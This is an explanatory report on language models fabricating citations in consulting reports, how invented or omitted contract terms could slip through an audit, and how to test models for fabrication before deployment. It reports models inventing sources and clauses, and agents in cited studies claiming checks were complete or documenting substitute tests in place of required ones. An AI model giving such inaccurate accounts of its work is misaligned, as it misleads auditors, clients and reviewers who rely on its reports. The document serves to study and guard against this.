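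On 3 October, just before a long weekend in much of the country, the department posted a revised version without the quotation and the nonexistent papers. Infinity Compliance's *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report* quotes a new appendix disclosing the use of OpenAI's GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure service. The department had licensed and hosted the software. Deloitte did not answer when the Associated Press asked whether AI had generated the errors, though the disclosure makes it likely.

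Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. GPTZero puts the refund at A$98,000, about 22% of the total, and CFO Dive gives a similar figure of about US$60,000. Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator, said Deloitte should return the whole fee.

### Whether the findings survive without the invented sources

The department said that the substance of the review stood and its recommendations had not changed, and Deloitte wrote that the corrections did not affect its findings. This is plausible for the main part of the work. According to Austaxpolicy, Deloitte examined whether the rules in the software could be traced to the underlying law and policies. The evidence for that comes from the code, the legislation and the policy documents, which an invented book by a law professor would not change. Austaxpolicy also mentions a separate report in which the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that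 agencies had unlawfully cancelled payments under the framework, so criticism of the system did not depend on Deloitte's review.

Rudge thought the invented court quotation a more serious error than the false academic references, because comparing software with the law requires knowing how courts interpret the law. Suppose a statute lets officials stop a payment only after considering the person's reasons. Whether an automatic check counts as considering them is a legal question, and a reviewer who relied on an invented ruling could approve unlawful code. The department did have another source of legal advice. Region quotes its Secretary, Natalie James, as saying that a legal review was under way alongside the assurance review.

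Deloitte's unchanged recommendations are only weak evidence that the findings were sound, because the remaining sources may not support every conclusion. Checking this would require listing each conclusion with its sources, removing the invented sources, and seeing whether the rest still support it. If no conclusion depended on the invented papers, that would also support another of Rudge's criticisms, that Deloitte had used academic work as "tokens of legitimacy" without reading it.

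The department relied on the review in a general sense, since it paid for the work and cited it as part of its effort to make lawful decisions. There is no public evidence that any official based a decision on an invented source.

The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte nearly $1.6 million for a 526-page report on its shortage of nurses and doctors, which it released in May 2025. That November, The Independent, a local news outlet, reported that Deloitte had based conclusions about cost-effectiveness on papers that did not exist (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). Some of the invented papers were attributed to real researchers, including Gail Tomblin Murphy, who had worked with only three of her six supposed co-authors.

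Deloitte Canada said it stood by its recommendations and was making "a small number of citation corrections" that did not affect the findings. But if the only study cited for a conclusion about cost-effectiveness does not exist, deleting the reference leaves the conclusion without support, unless Deloitte can show that the figures came from another source.

### Four more cases and what the counts mean

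GPTZero then set up an automated search of consulting firms' public reports. The first result was an article on EY Canada in its series *Chasing the Hallucinations*. Raconteur reports the total for EY, and Tech Times UK's *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026) reports the total for Accenture. The other two totals come from the GPTZero series.

| Publisher and document | Problems made public | Citations GPTZero classed as false |
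|---|---|---|
| EY Canada, on fraud in loyalty schemes (2025) | First half of 2026 | 16 of 27, with 4 more in doubt |
| KPMG, on customer service and AI agents (2025) | June 2026 | 16 of 45, with 12 too vague to identify |
| PwC Middle East, four reports (2024–2026) | July 2026 | 4 |
| Accenture and IE University, on AI in African farming (2025) | November 2026 | 15 of 89 |

The counts of hallucinated citations include both invented sources and real ones cited incorrectly. GPTZero counts a citation as hallucinated if, for example, it has an invented title, combines two publications, or rewords a real title in a way that people seldom do. A reader can usually trace a reworded title to a real page, but only a study that doesn't exist is a fabricated source in the strict sense.

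EY's report cites some clearly fabricated sources, such as a 2022 McKinsey "Loyalty Economics Report". Other cases are less certain. For four of the eight examples GPTZero lists, its stated reason is that no page exists at the web address given. The articles could have moved, and GPTZero's definition does not count a dead link as a sign of AI. GPTZero says an employee checked the results by hand. EY withdrew the report and told Information Age that it was reviewing how the publication had come about.

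### Altered titles and unsupported claims

For KPMG, GPTZero published its verdict on every citation, so its totals can be checked, and they are correct. It also judged whether the likely source supported KPMG's claim, except where it could not identify one. Combining the two sets of verdicts, in GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, gives this breakdown:

| Verdict on the citation | Source supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
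|---|---|---|---|
| Exists (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unsure (12) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucination (16) | 6 | 4 | 6 |

GPTZero found a likely original source for all 16 "hallucinated" citations. For example, KPMG cited "Laura: In-Car Experience with ChatGPT", apparently for a real Škoda page about the carmaker's voice assistant Laura. Six of the 16 led to a source that supported the claim. Of the five citations GPTZero accepted as accurate, three had a wrong author or year and only one fully supported what KPMG wrote. Checking only that the sources exist would therefore have missed many of the report's problems.

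GPTZero says around half of the claims appear to be fake or misattributed. Its table lists 14 of the 45 claims as unsupported and 7 as partly supported, so "around half" is right only if the partly supported claims count as failures. One of the 14 may only have a misplaced footnote.

KPMG claimed without support that Verbund, an Austrian electricity company, used AI agents to manage household appliances and car charging. The likely source is a press release about Verbund's investment in a Swedish start-up, which mentions neither agents nor electric cars. For a claim about AI agents at a Japanese railway company, KPMG cited a 2019 press release that does not mention AI.

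Swiss Federal Railways, Transport for London, the bank UBS and Britain's National Health Service all disputed what a KPMG report said about them, according to EMARKETER's *AI hallucinations spark a trust crisis for consulting firms*. KPMG removed the report. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report* reports that the Financial Times had verified the errors. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed.

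GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined four PwC Middle East reports and found only four false citations, as GPTZero defines them. One was to a journal article on electric cars and air quality in Riyadh that GPTZero could not find, and another partly matched a real article but had the wrong authors and date. In a 2025 report, PwC wrote that public bodies in Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia used its "Citizen Pulse" system for collecting feedback from citizens. It cited three government websites and a software company's press release, none of which mentioned the system.

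GPTZero concludes that PwC appears to have invented both a product and its customers. The evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that PwC's claims about the four countries had no visible basis. GPTZero found signs of earlier PwC surveys in Australia under the same name, and a government could use a product without saying so publicly. PwC could settle the matter by naming a customer.

One of PwC's errors was probably a misreading of a real source. PwC wrote that China had 13 million public charging points for electric cars and cited the International Energy Agency, whose figure was 3.58 million. In the agency's data, 13 million is the number of electric cars sold in China. A company planning to build chargers could lose money by relying on PwC's figure.

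The Accenture case is the least settled. GPTZero flagged 31 citations, 15 of them in the farming paper. The other 16 were in two research papers by Accenture employees (7 of 102 citations in one and 9 of 54 in the other), which were not official company publications. Tech Times UK calls the flagged citations "fake" in its headline, but the article explains that some cite real publications with wrong details. *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (Cawley, 2026) similarly calls the 15 in the farming paper "fictitious".

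That paper claimed that AI had raised the accuracy of detecting a cocoa disease in Colombia and Ecuador to 99.1%. According to GPTZero, the cited study was about cocoa in Africa. Accenture told the Financial Times that its review had found human error and "no evidence" of AI hallucination, but declined to explain how it had reached this conclusion. It said it would correct and republish the paper. People do make such mistakes, and Toby Murray, quoted by Tech Times UK, pointed out in May that citation tools such as Google Scholar also produce errors. A wrong author or date is therefore weaker evidence of AI use than a study that does not exist.

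### From a draft to other people's articles

Deloitte Canada replied that AI had not written the report but that staff had used it "to support a small number of research citations", which suggests how some of the false references arose. An author who writes a sentence first and then asks a model for a source is assuming that one exists. The model may invent a source or, if it can search, return a loosely related page and reword the title. GPTZero suspects that something similar happened at KPMG, where somebody may have asked a research tool for companies using AI agents in each country.

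When an author copies a reference invented by a language model into a draft, it looks like all the others. Consulting firms often cite only a title, a publisher and a year, with no link, which makes the problem harder to notice. A colleague reading the draft for its argument has little reason to check such a footnote. Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor quoted by CFO Dive, recommends reviewing AI output "as if it were prepared by an intern or new hire".

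Other people can rely on a false reference after it is published. GPTZero traced the fabricated McKinsey report that EY cited to a blog post on Financial IT, a British financial technology site, which had listed it under the same title six months earlier. EY had probably copied the existing fabrication. More than 60 Australian newspapers later carried a Canberra Times article that referred to EY's report. ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity repeated figures from the report when GPTZero asked them about loyalty fraud. The newspapers and chatbots did not necessarily repeat the McKinsey reference, but they brought the report to readers who would never see its list of sources.

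A check with three steps would have stopped most of these errors before publication:

1. Find the source itself, on the publisher's website or in a library catalogue. This would have exposed Crawford's book and the McKinsey report. Finding the title in a search engine is not enough, because a search for the McKinsey report could have led to the blog post that listed it.
2. Compare the author, title and date with the original. This would have caught most of the wrong details in KPMG's references.
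3. Find the passage that supports the claim. Anyone who searched the judgment for the judge's words would have discovered that they were not there. The same step would have caught the cocoa study and the Chinese charging points.

Checking all 141 citations in the Australian report would have taken less than 12 hours at five minutes each. The best time to check a reference is when the author adds it, because the author can still drop the claim if no source can be found. Someone who discovers the problem just before publication may be tempted to keep the claim and substitute another reference.

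Readers can find some errors without checking outside sources. EY gave $200 billion as the value of all loyalty points in one place and as the value of unused points in another. It also wrote that 30–50% of points go unused, so if unused points were worth $200 billion, all points would be worth at least $400 billion.

GPTZero's tool can do part of the checking by searching the web and academic databases for each reference. The company told Fortune (2026) that the tool is more than 99% accurate, but its KPMG article defines this more narrowly as catching 99 of 100 flawed citations. Because the tool flags anything it cannot find online, false alarms are more common than misses. Suppose a report has 200 citations, four of them invented. A tool that catches all four and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will produce about 24 flags, and only one in six will be an invented source. The list is a useful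 starting point for someone with library access, but a flag does not prove that a source is false.

### No rate, and no audit opinions

These cases can't be used to calculate how often consulting reports contain invented sources, because GPTZero searched for reports with problems and wrote about the ones it found. GPTZero also checked 4,841 papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found hallucinated citations in at least 53, or about 1.1%. That rate may not apply to consulting reports, because researchers and consultants write differently.

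GPTZero also profits from the alarm these cases cause. It promoted the EY investigation through a communications firm, which described the report as "72% AI-generated" in an email, according to Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations*. Raconteur describes the figure as a 72% chance that AI wrote the entire text, which is a different claim. GPTZero's interest is a reason to check its counts, but anyone can do so by looking up the cited titles. The strongest findings also have independent support from Rudge in Australia and from the organisations that disputed KPMG's claims.

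These cases show that false references can get past the people who approve publications at these firms, but they are not evidence that invented sources have reached audit files. None of the documents is an audit opinion on a company's accounts. Deloitte's Australian work included a "statement of assurance", but it concerned software and policy, and Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) warned everyone except the Australian government not to rely on it. The EY and PwC papers were closer to advertising. EY's consultants used theirs to promote cybersecurity services, according to International Accounting Bulletin, and PwC's were meant to help win consulting work. Auditors also have legal duties that do not apply to such papers.

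### Refunds, withdrawals and company rules

The Australian repayment is the only documented refund. When Paoli wrote about the Canadian report in November 2025, there was no public information about a possible refund. No client had commissioned the other publications, so there was no fee to return.

EY and KPMG withdrew their reports, Deloitte corrected its two, and Accenture promised to correct the farming paper. PwC Middle East told eWeek that it was updating "a limited number of supporting citations" (*GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports*). New citations would help where PwC had described a real source wrongly, but PwC would still need a source showing that the four governments used Citizen Pulse.

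There is less evidence of changes to contracts or company rules. Deloitte disclosed its use of AI in the revised Australian report, but only after Rudge had found the errors. A deputy secretary at DEWR also wrote to Deloitte about the errors, in a letter the department later released. Accenture's academic partner, IE University, said it would strengthen its safeguards. EY referred to an existing commitment to responsible AI use, and a KPMG spokesperson told Going Concern that the firm expected staff to follow its guidelines, which already required them to validate content and verify sources. Those guidelines should have prevented the errors, but KPMG had no effective way of making sure that staff followed them.

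## How false output can pass through an audit

An audit goes through more checks than a consulting paper. Junior staff record each test in a working paper, a more senior auditor reviews it, and the engagement partner, who leads the audit, signs the opinion. An invented fact can still go undetected if the reviewer and the partner rely on the working paper without opening the original document.

### From an AI summary to a signed opinion

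A hypothetical manufacturer of packaging machines ends its financial year on 31 December. One machine, sold for $600,000, leaves the factory on 29 December. The contract lets the customer reject the machine until it passes a test run at the customer's plant, which it does on 15 January. The sale therefore belongs in January, but the company has recorded it in December. The auditors have set materiality at $250,000, so the mistake is large enough to matter.

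An auditor asks a general-purpose model to summarise the delivery terms in a contract for the sale of a machine. The summary gives the right customer, price and date, but adds that under clause 14.2 ownership passes to the customer when the machine leaves the factory. The contract has no clause 14.2. Many sales contracts contain a term like this, so the model is likely to generate one, and the clause number makes it look as if it came from the document.

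American auditors work under two sets of standards. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, sets the AS standards for listed companies, and the AICPA, the accountants' institute, sets the AU-C standards for private ones. CalCPA, California's society of accountants, summarises what both sets require of work done with AI.

AS 1105 requires auditors to evaluate the relevance and reliability of information that they obtain or process with technology-based tools. An auditor who looked for clause 14.2 in the contract would see within a minute that it was made up. But the auditor may check only the customer, price and date against the contract, find that they match, and trust the rest of the output.

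The auditor then writes "Ownership passes on dispatch (contract, clause 14.2)" in the working paper, which cites the contract instead of the model. Under AU-C 230, the working papers must allow an experienced auditor from outside the audit to understand what the AI did, the basis for the conclusions, and how the team judged the output. CalCPA adds that a general note about using an AI tool is not enough. Leaving out the model breaks AU-C 230, but a reader can't tell from the page that anything is missing.

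In the revenue test that follows, the auditor traces the sale to the customer's order, the invoice and the shipping record, all of which are genuine. The machine left on 29 December. Because of the false clause, the working paper wrongly gives that as the date of the sale, so the shipping record appears to confirm it and the auditor records no exception. AS 2301 requires auditors to investigate the items that a technology-assisted analysis picks out, but here it picked out none.

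Finally, a senior auditor reviews the working paper. According to CalCPA's account of the AICPA's guidance, AI output alone is not sufficient audit evidence. In this file, three documents support the amount and the dispatch date, but only the model's output supports the rule that connects dispatch with the sale. The reviewer will find the fabrication by opening the contract, but not by checking that the figures agree. If the reviewer misses it, the partner may rely on it and sign an opinion on accounts that overstate revenue by $600,000, and a bank may then lend against those accounts.

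The auditors might still catch it through other work. If they ask the customer to confirm that it owed $600,000 on 31 December, the customer may reply that it had not yet accepted the machine.

### When the tool reports that it found nothing

The model could cause the same misstatement by missing a contract term instead of inventing one. Suppose it overlooks the test-run condition, which is in a schedule at the back of the contract, and reports that it found no acceptance conditions. The auditor again concludes that the sale took place on dispatch. The UK Financial Reporting Council's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) lists such omissions separately from hallucinations.

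A reviewer can check an invented clause by looking it up, but can check a report that nothing was found only by repeating the search. The audit team also expects to find nothing in most contracts, so such a report raises little suspicion.

Finding omissions takes more effort than checking what a model lists, and the difference grows with the number of documents. Suppose a model searches 400 contracts for acceptance conditions. It lists one condition in each of 12 contracts and reports none in the other 388, but three of those 388 do contain one. A reviewer can check every listed condition by opening 12 contracts. If the reviewer also reads 25 of the other 388, chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one of the three omissions is about 18%. The reviewer would have to read about 80 for an even chance.

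A model that omits part of a check also fabricates if it reports the check as complete, as many of the agents did in the file-review tests by Smyth and colleagues. If a model opened 300 of the 400 contracts but reported searching them all, the log of opened files would expose the false claim. The log would not show that a model had opened the right contract but overlooked the schedule.

### Detecting an error, locating it and citing the rule

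Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*, tested whether models could do more than recognise that something was wrong. They took 371 financial statements from large American companies and added transaction histories, which GPT-4 had generated from examples by accounting students. They then inserted errors of four kinds: a missing row, a wrong number, a superfluous row or an item in the wrong category. On 150 random samples with one error each, the two models performed as follows:

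| Stage | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the statement incorrect | 100% | 100% |
| Identified the kind of error | 76% | 90% |
| Located the faulty entry | 42% | 74% |
| Right accounting standard ranked first | 14% | 26% |
| Right standard among the first five | 36% | 52% |
| Succeeded at every stage | 2.5% | 4.1% |

Both models also recognised all the error-free statements. Perfect results on statements with and without errors suggest that this part of the test was easy. *Automating Financial Statement Audits* also provides little evidence about materiality because, as *FinVerBench* (2026) points out, it does not vary the size of the errors systematically.

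The models were clearly weak at citing standards, but the wrong standards they cited were real ones, because a search program picked each standard from a fixed database. The evidence that the models explained errors badly is less clear. Wang and colleagues scored explanations by their similarity to a reference text, and GPT-4's average of 0.878 was above their pass mark of 0.85. The 4.1% for a complete audit is low partly because the corrected table had to match the reference almost word for word.

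Real filings are much harder to search. American listed companies file their accounts in XBRL, a format that attaches a machine-readable tag to each figure. *FinAuditing* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on three tasks, using 1,102 questions built from 218 such filings. Each question came with about 34,000 tokens of material.

One task was to find tags that were wrong for their context, such as "cash and cash equivalents" where the rules allowed only "cash". The best model, DeepSeek-V3, had at least one correct answer among its first twenty on 12% of the questions. In another task, the researchers named two items with a faulty relationship and asked which of three kinds of fault it was, and GPT-4o was right 92% of the time. The remaining task was to extract a reported figure and calculate what it should have been. The best model managed this on only 14%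 of the questions.

GPT-4o could therefore classify a fault that someone had already pointed out, but it seldom found a wrong tag by itself. In the earlier study, models detected errors better than they explained them, but detection there meant judging one table right or wrong, which is much easier than finding the wrong tag in a long filing. Even in that study, GPT-4 located the faulty entry in only 74% of cases.

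The FinAuditing scores probably understate what the models could do, because the researchers limited each answer to 512 tokens, which left little room to work through the problem. The test's correct answers came from automatic checks by the XBRL standards body's data quality committee, so an auditor could find the same errors by running those checks without a language model.

Detecting fraud requires more judgement. *AuditFraudBench* (2026) used real filings and US enforcement records to test whether models could identify misleading accounts. The models had difficulty combining the figures with management's explanations and later corrections, and larger models were not consistently better. The test covered only some GPT and DeepSeek models and open models with up to 32 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence about the strongest current systems.

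### Current models on audit working papers

In *FinancialAuditBench*, Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on current models. They created six fictional companies with an average of 179 files each, using statistics from real audits to make the figures realistic. Each of the 45 tasks required a model to complete a working paper from a company's records, bank confirmations and other evidence. Eleven models each tried every task eight times. A working paper passed only if it met all the applicable criteria, about ten on average, covering selected figures, calculations and conclusions.

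Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 69% of single attempts. It passed 44% of the tasks in all eight attempts and 87% at least once. If every task had been equally hard, it would have passed only about 5% of them all eight times, so the failures cluster on particular tasks. Running the model a second time would expose some of the errors, but it failed 13% of the tasks in all eight attempts.

The results also depend heavily on the kind of working paper:

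| Working paper | Auditor's estimated time | Median model time | Average pass rate, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness of journal entries | 2–4 hours | 7 minutes | 95% |
| Money owed to suppliers | 4–6 hours | 9 minutes | 68% |
| Cash | 3–5 hours | 8 minutes | 56% |
| Fixed assets, such as machinery | 2–4 hours | 8 minutes | 54% |
| Debt | 3–5 hours | 8 minutes | 52% |
| Risk testing of journal entries | 6–10 hours | 12 minutes | 17% |
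| Revenue | 8–12 hours | 10 minutes | 8% |
| Money owed by customers | 6–10 hours | 12 minutes | 4% |

Revenue, the subject of the imaginary $600,000 sale, was among the hardest areas, but the best model still met 89% of the criteria on average. A reviewer would therefore have received a mostly correct working paper, which makes the remaining errors easier to miss.

The models ran at their default or recommended settings, mostly medium reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra passed 24% of the time at low effort, 44% at medium and 71% at the maximum, where each attempt cost $8.27 instead of $2.96. Current models can therefore exceed the 69% recorded for Opus 5.5.

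Auditors who read the models' working papers found examples close to both of the failures described above. In one, a model checked a shipping schedule that lacked the necessary detail and concluded that the information was unavailable, although the full shipping log contained it. In another, the procedure required testing transactions from after year-end, but the files did not include any. The model documented work on transactions from during the year instead of leaving the item open. If a reader took this as the required test, it would amount to a fabricated check, even though every transaction in it was real.

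Huang and colleagues did not count how often these failures occurred. They also did not score parts of a working paper affected by missing or imperfect information, to avoid penalising models for gaps in the files. Fabrication would have been most likely in those parts, as in the tasks removed from APEX-Accounting. A working paper could also pass despite errors that the selected criteria did not cover. Several of the researchers work for the audit company Modus, which supported the research, though they have published the tasks and grading code for others to check.

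*VERA-8B* (2026) measures unsupported claims more directly. It requires a model to give admissible evidence from company filings for each audit risk, and counts the claims that have none. On 310 test cases, a small model trained for this task scored 0.88 out of 1 at identifying categories of risk, while the best rival built for finance scored 0.65. The small model also beat the general-purpose models tested. This supports designing a system for its task, although the team that built the winning model also ran the comparison.

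### Using another model as the reviewer

Huang and colleagues tested whether a second model would catch the first model's errors in audit work. They gave ten models the same 45 completed working papers, of which 13 met all the criteria. After Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed and corrected the papers, 28 met all the criteria, compared with only 15 after GPT-6 Astra's review. Every model improved the papers on average, but some papers became worse.

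Review by a strong model is useful, but 17 of the 45 papers still failed after the best model had reviewed them. The test does not show whether the models were good at noticing invented facts in particular. A reviewing model may also make the same mistake as the model that wrote the paper, especially if it searches only the same obvious document.

### What human reviewers catch

Human review has advantages. An auditor can call the customer, ask the client for a missing schedule and recognise a contract term that makes no sense for that business. In the bookkeeping study described earlier, quality did not fall when accountants worked with AI-enabled software. Reviewers can easily correct most fabrications once they look at the source.

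*Counting the Bandages* (2026) illustrates the last point with a simulation in which language models reviewed business briefs, some containing a deliberately wrong figure, and could look up the sources. All 20 reviews that looked up a line exposing the wrong figure corrected it. The 16 wrong figures that got through were all in briefs whose reviewers never looked at such a line.

Reviewers checked less when they believed the drafter made fewer errors. The drafter's true error rate was 30%. When the prompt stated this, every reviewer looked something up and no wrong figure reached the client. When the prompt gave the rate as 3%, reviewers looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. Human reviewers may behave differently, but they also have to choose between saving time and opening the source.

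The detection rate also depended on the kind of error. Reviewers caught 89% of the wrong figures that came from another company and so appeared twice in the draft, compared with 44–67% for other kinds of error. This fits the argument about omissions, since an error that leaves a visible trace is easier to find.

In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra work and when they viewed AI more favourably. Researchers call this tendency to rely too much on automated output automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research that divides the resulting mistakes into following wrong advice and missing problems that the system did not flag. An auditor who accepts clause 14.2 follows wrong advice, while one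 who accepts that a contract has no acceptance conditions misses a problem that the system did not flag.

Asking a model to explain its answer is not a reliable way to catch false output. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, and they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task without the model. A clause number linked to the page would make an answer easy to check, but a paragraph of fluent reasoning about delivery terms would not. In FinancialAuditBench, current models also made checking harder than necessary by writing too much about how they had reached an answer and too little about what the evidence indicated.

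Making people decide before they see the model's answer has also reduced over-reliance in experiments. An auditor could read the delivery terms and note what they say before checking the summary. But *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) cautions that this may not work as well in professional accounting. Compulsory checks take up scarce time, can become a formality, and may make an auditor more attached to a mistaken first view.

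Auditors can also trust AI too little. Gies Business (2026), the business school of the University of Illinois, describes two experiments on how auditors respond to advice that a specialist has prepared with AI. According to the Illinois CPA Society (2026), a company's management proposed an aggressive discount rate, the rate used to convert future income into a present value. The specialist always warned that it was aggressive, and the researchers varied only how much the specialist had relied on AI. Auditors who had just been reminded of their weakest skills, often digital ones, tended to give less weight to the AI-supported advice. Distrust of AI would have favoured the client's misleading figure here, so scepticism is useful only if it leads the auditor to check.

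No published experiment appears to measure how often accountants catch fabricated AI output. Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, propose two experiments on a related question. They predict that automation will reduce auditors' motivation and worsen their judgement, but the proposal contains no results.

A McKinsey survey of organisations using generative AI, cited in Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI*, suggests that much AI output receives little or no review. Of the respondents, 27% said that employees reviewed all output before use, and a similar share said that employees checked 20% or less. The survey covered many kinds of business, and audit firms have stricter rules. David Wood, an accounting professor quoted in Accounting Today's *Humans*, has seen few serious AI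 errors. In his experience, the most common problem is a small hallucination that a user copies without reviewing it.

### Who answers for the error

The audit firm and the engagement partner answer for the audit, whatever software they used, and in the UK the FRC holds them fully responsible for its quality. A partner could not defend the opinion on the packaging company by saying that a model had invented clause 14.2, because the partner's team had a duty to obtain evidence for it.

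A case that didn't involve AI shows how a regulator can divide the blame for false audit evidence. In November 2025, the FRC fined the accounting firm BDO and two of its partners more than £6 million in total for failing to prevent a senior manager, Amanda Nightingale, from creating false evidence, according to Bloomberg Law's *BDO’s Forged Audit Reports Highlight Oversight Issues at UK Firm* (2025). The FRC had already taken action against Nightingale. When a model fabricates evidence, a regulator can't discipline the model, but it can ask who chose the tool, who relied on its output and who approved the working paper.

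American cases also distinguish between the person and the firm. *PCAOB Sanctions Former Audit Partner and Audit Firm* (2025), by the law firm King & Spalding, reports that in December 2025 the PCAOB sanctioned a former partner for issuing four audit reports without enough evidence or professional scepticism, and her former firm for poor quality control. In another case summarised by King & Spalding, the PCAOB found insufficient evidence behind revenue tests in three audits. In one audit, none of the working papers recorded who had performed and reviewed the work. The regulator could bring the same charges over a revenue test based on an invented clause without proving how the model produced the clause.

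The client remains responsible for its own accounts. The packaging company had the signed contract and should have recorded the sale in January whether or not its auditor noticed. This responsibility matters more as companies use AI in their own reporting. In a survey covered by Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*, 26% of executives said AI errors had reached their board or people outside the company.

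The software supplier doesn't sign the audit opinion and has no duties under the auditing standards. An audit firm could try to recover its losses from the supplier, but the outcome would depend on their contract, what the supplier had promised about accuracy, and whether the firm had used the product as instructed. Even if the claim succeeded, the firm would still be responsible to its regulator.

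### No public case so far

No published inspection report or enforcement decision appears to trace a failed audit to fabricated AI output. CalCPA reports that recent PCAOB inspections found problems with how firms used AI to test journal entries, but it does not name the inspection reports. It describes firms that used AI to pick out unusual entries without documenting how they had set up the system, what data it used or how they had dealt with false alarms.

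A case might not exist yet because audit firms use generative AI mainly for administration and research, such as drafting memos and summarising accounting policies, and have only begun to use it in substantive testing, according to a PCAOB staff paper cited by CalCPA. Barbour (2026) also explains in *FRC issues new guidance to support audit firms using emerging AI technologies* that the FRC's guidance was not a response to known deficiencies in audits.

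*Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports better audit quality across a broad range of firms inspected in 2025. *AI: Building Better Independent Auditors?* (2026) reports that EY's deficiency rate fell from 28% to 5% in a year, which the firm partly credited to its investment in AI. EY made other changes at the same time, so the fall is weak evidence that AI improved its audits, but it does count against the idea that AI has already caused widespread failures.

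The absence of enforcement cases is less reassuring, because there have been few cases of any kind. *Audit Enforcement Actions Fall Sharply in 2025* (Ho, 2026) reports that American regulators began 39 actions against auditors in 2025, a third fewer than the year before. The PCAOB's enforcement order in July 2026 was its first since January, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB issues first enforcement order since January*. Cases can also take many years. Nightingale's false evidence dated back to 2015, a decade before the fines against BDO.

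Audit firms may not know about such errors. In 2025, the FRC reviewed how six large firms monitored their automated tools. Board Agenda's *Auditors warned they remain accountable despite use of AI* (2026) reports that most had a process for approving them, but none monitored how the tools affected audit quality.

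## How to build a pre-deployment test for fabrication

Before anyone relies on a system's output, a company can measure how often the system invents contract terms by testing it on contracts whose terms people have already established. For example, a food wholesaler with 20,000 supplier contracts might want a general-purpose model to read each contract and enter the payment terms in its accounting software, which will then pay invoices automatically. This task is outside the model's purpose until someone tests the model on it, even if the model does well on public tests.

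### Defining the task

The wholesaler first writes down what the system has to produce for each contract: the number of days allowed for payment, the event from which they run (such as receipt of the invoice), and the relevant clause, quoted word for word. The system may also reply "not stated", "conflicting terms" or "document missing", so the format never forces it to guess. *ContractEval* (2025), a test of contract review, similarly tells models to reply "no related clause" when they find nothing relevant.

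The task also needs boundaries. The wholesaler limits it to signed supplier contracts in English, with their amendments, and excludes leases, handwritten documents and questions about whether an invoice is correct. The test should still include a few excluded documents to check that the system declines them.

The wholesaler has to test the whole system, which includes the model version, its reasoning effort, the prompt and the software that turns scanned pages into text. If that software cuts contracts off after 50 pages, the model won't receive a payment schedule on page 60.

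### Four kinds of contract

The wholesaler draws 300 contracts at random from its own files to estimate the error rate in daily use. Fabrication is most likely when contract terms are missing or conflicting, but few of these contracts will have such terms, so the wholesaler adds 100 contracts of each of three harder kinds. FinBalance similarly included contradictory records, whereas APEX-Accounting removed tasks with incomplete information.

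| Contract | Right reply | Ordinary error | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: clause 7 allows 45 days | 45 days, quoting clause 7 | 54 days | 45 days, quoting a clause that does not exist |
| Incomplete: the terms are in Schedule C, which is not in the file | "Document missing" | 14 days, taken from the clause on returning faulty goods | 30 days, "as stated in Schedule C" |
| Contradictory: the contract allows 30 days and the signed order 60, with no rule on which prevails | "Conflicting terms", quoting both | 30 days, overlooking the order | 30 days, citing an invented rule that the contract prevails |
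| Unanswerable: the complete contract sets no payment period | "Not stated" | 12 months, taken from the warranty | 30 days, with invented wording |

An incomplete contract differs from an unanswerable one because a clerk can complete it by finding the missing schedule. If a contract has no payment period, local law may supply one, but that period is not a term of the contract.

The wholesaler can make some of the harder cases by editing ordinary contracts. Deleting clause 7 removes the answer from the contract, so a system that still answers "45 days" is not getting the figure from the clause. Edited contracts can contain clues that something was removed, such as a jump from clause 6 to clause 8, so the test should also include real contracts that lack the answer.

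### Fixing the right answers

Two specialists separately read each contract and write an answer key, and a third settles any disagreement. They finish before the system's first run, because seeing a plausible answer could influence them. A language model should not write the answer key, since it might make the same mistakes as the system under test.

In *A Few Good Clauses*, Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) used lawyers in this way for 24 public contracts. They compared five general-purpose models with Olava Extract, a model their company, Onit, had trained for contracts. On the payment term, F1 scores ranged from 0.475 for GPT-5.4 to 0.895 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Olava Extract scored 0.882. With so few contracts and only one run of each, a handful of different answers could change the order.

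Their scoring rule would not be strict enough for the wholesaler. A payment term counted as correct if the answer contained the lawyers' wording or the quoted passage overlapped with theirs, so a model could quote the right clause, give the wrong number of days and still pass. Lincoln and colleagues also chose contracts in which a first search had found at least 22 of the 26 terms they wanted, which left the models few opportunities to invent a missing one.

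Preparing the answers is the most expensive part of the test. If a contract takes 20 minutes to read and a reader costs $45 an hour, reading 600 contracts twice takes 400 hours and costs $18,000. Reading all 20,000 contracts once would cost $300,000. A company with only 1,000 contracts could read them all for $15,000, less than the cost of the test, so it would do better to skip both the test and the model.

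### Scoring errors and abstentions separately

The wholesaler counts five outcomes: correct answers, correct abstentions, unnecessary abstentions, ordinary errors and fabrications. A single accuracy figure would hide differences that matter to it. Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026) found the same problem in *LegalHalluLens*, where they asked four models which of 41 kinds of clause appeared in each of 510 commercial contracts.

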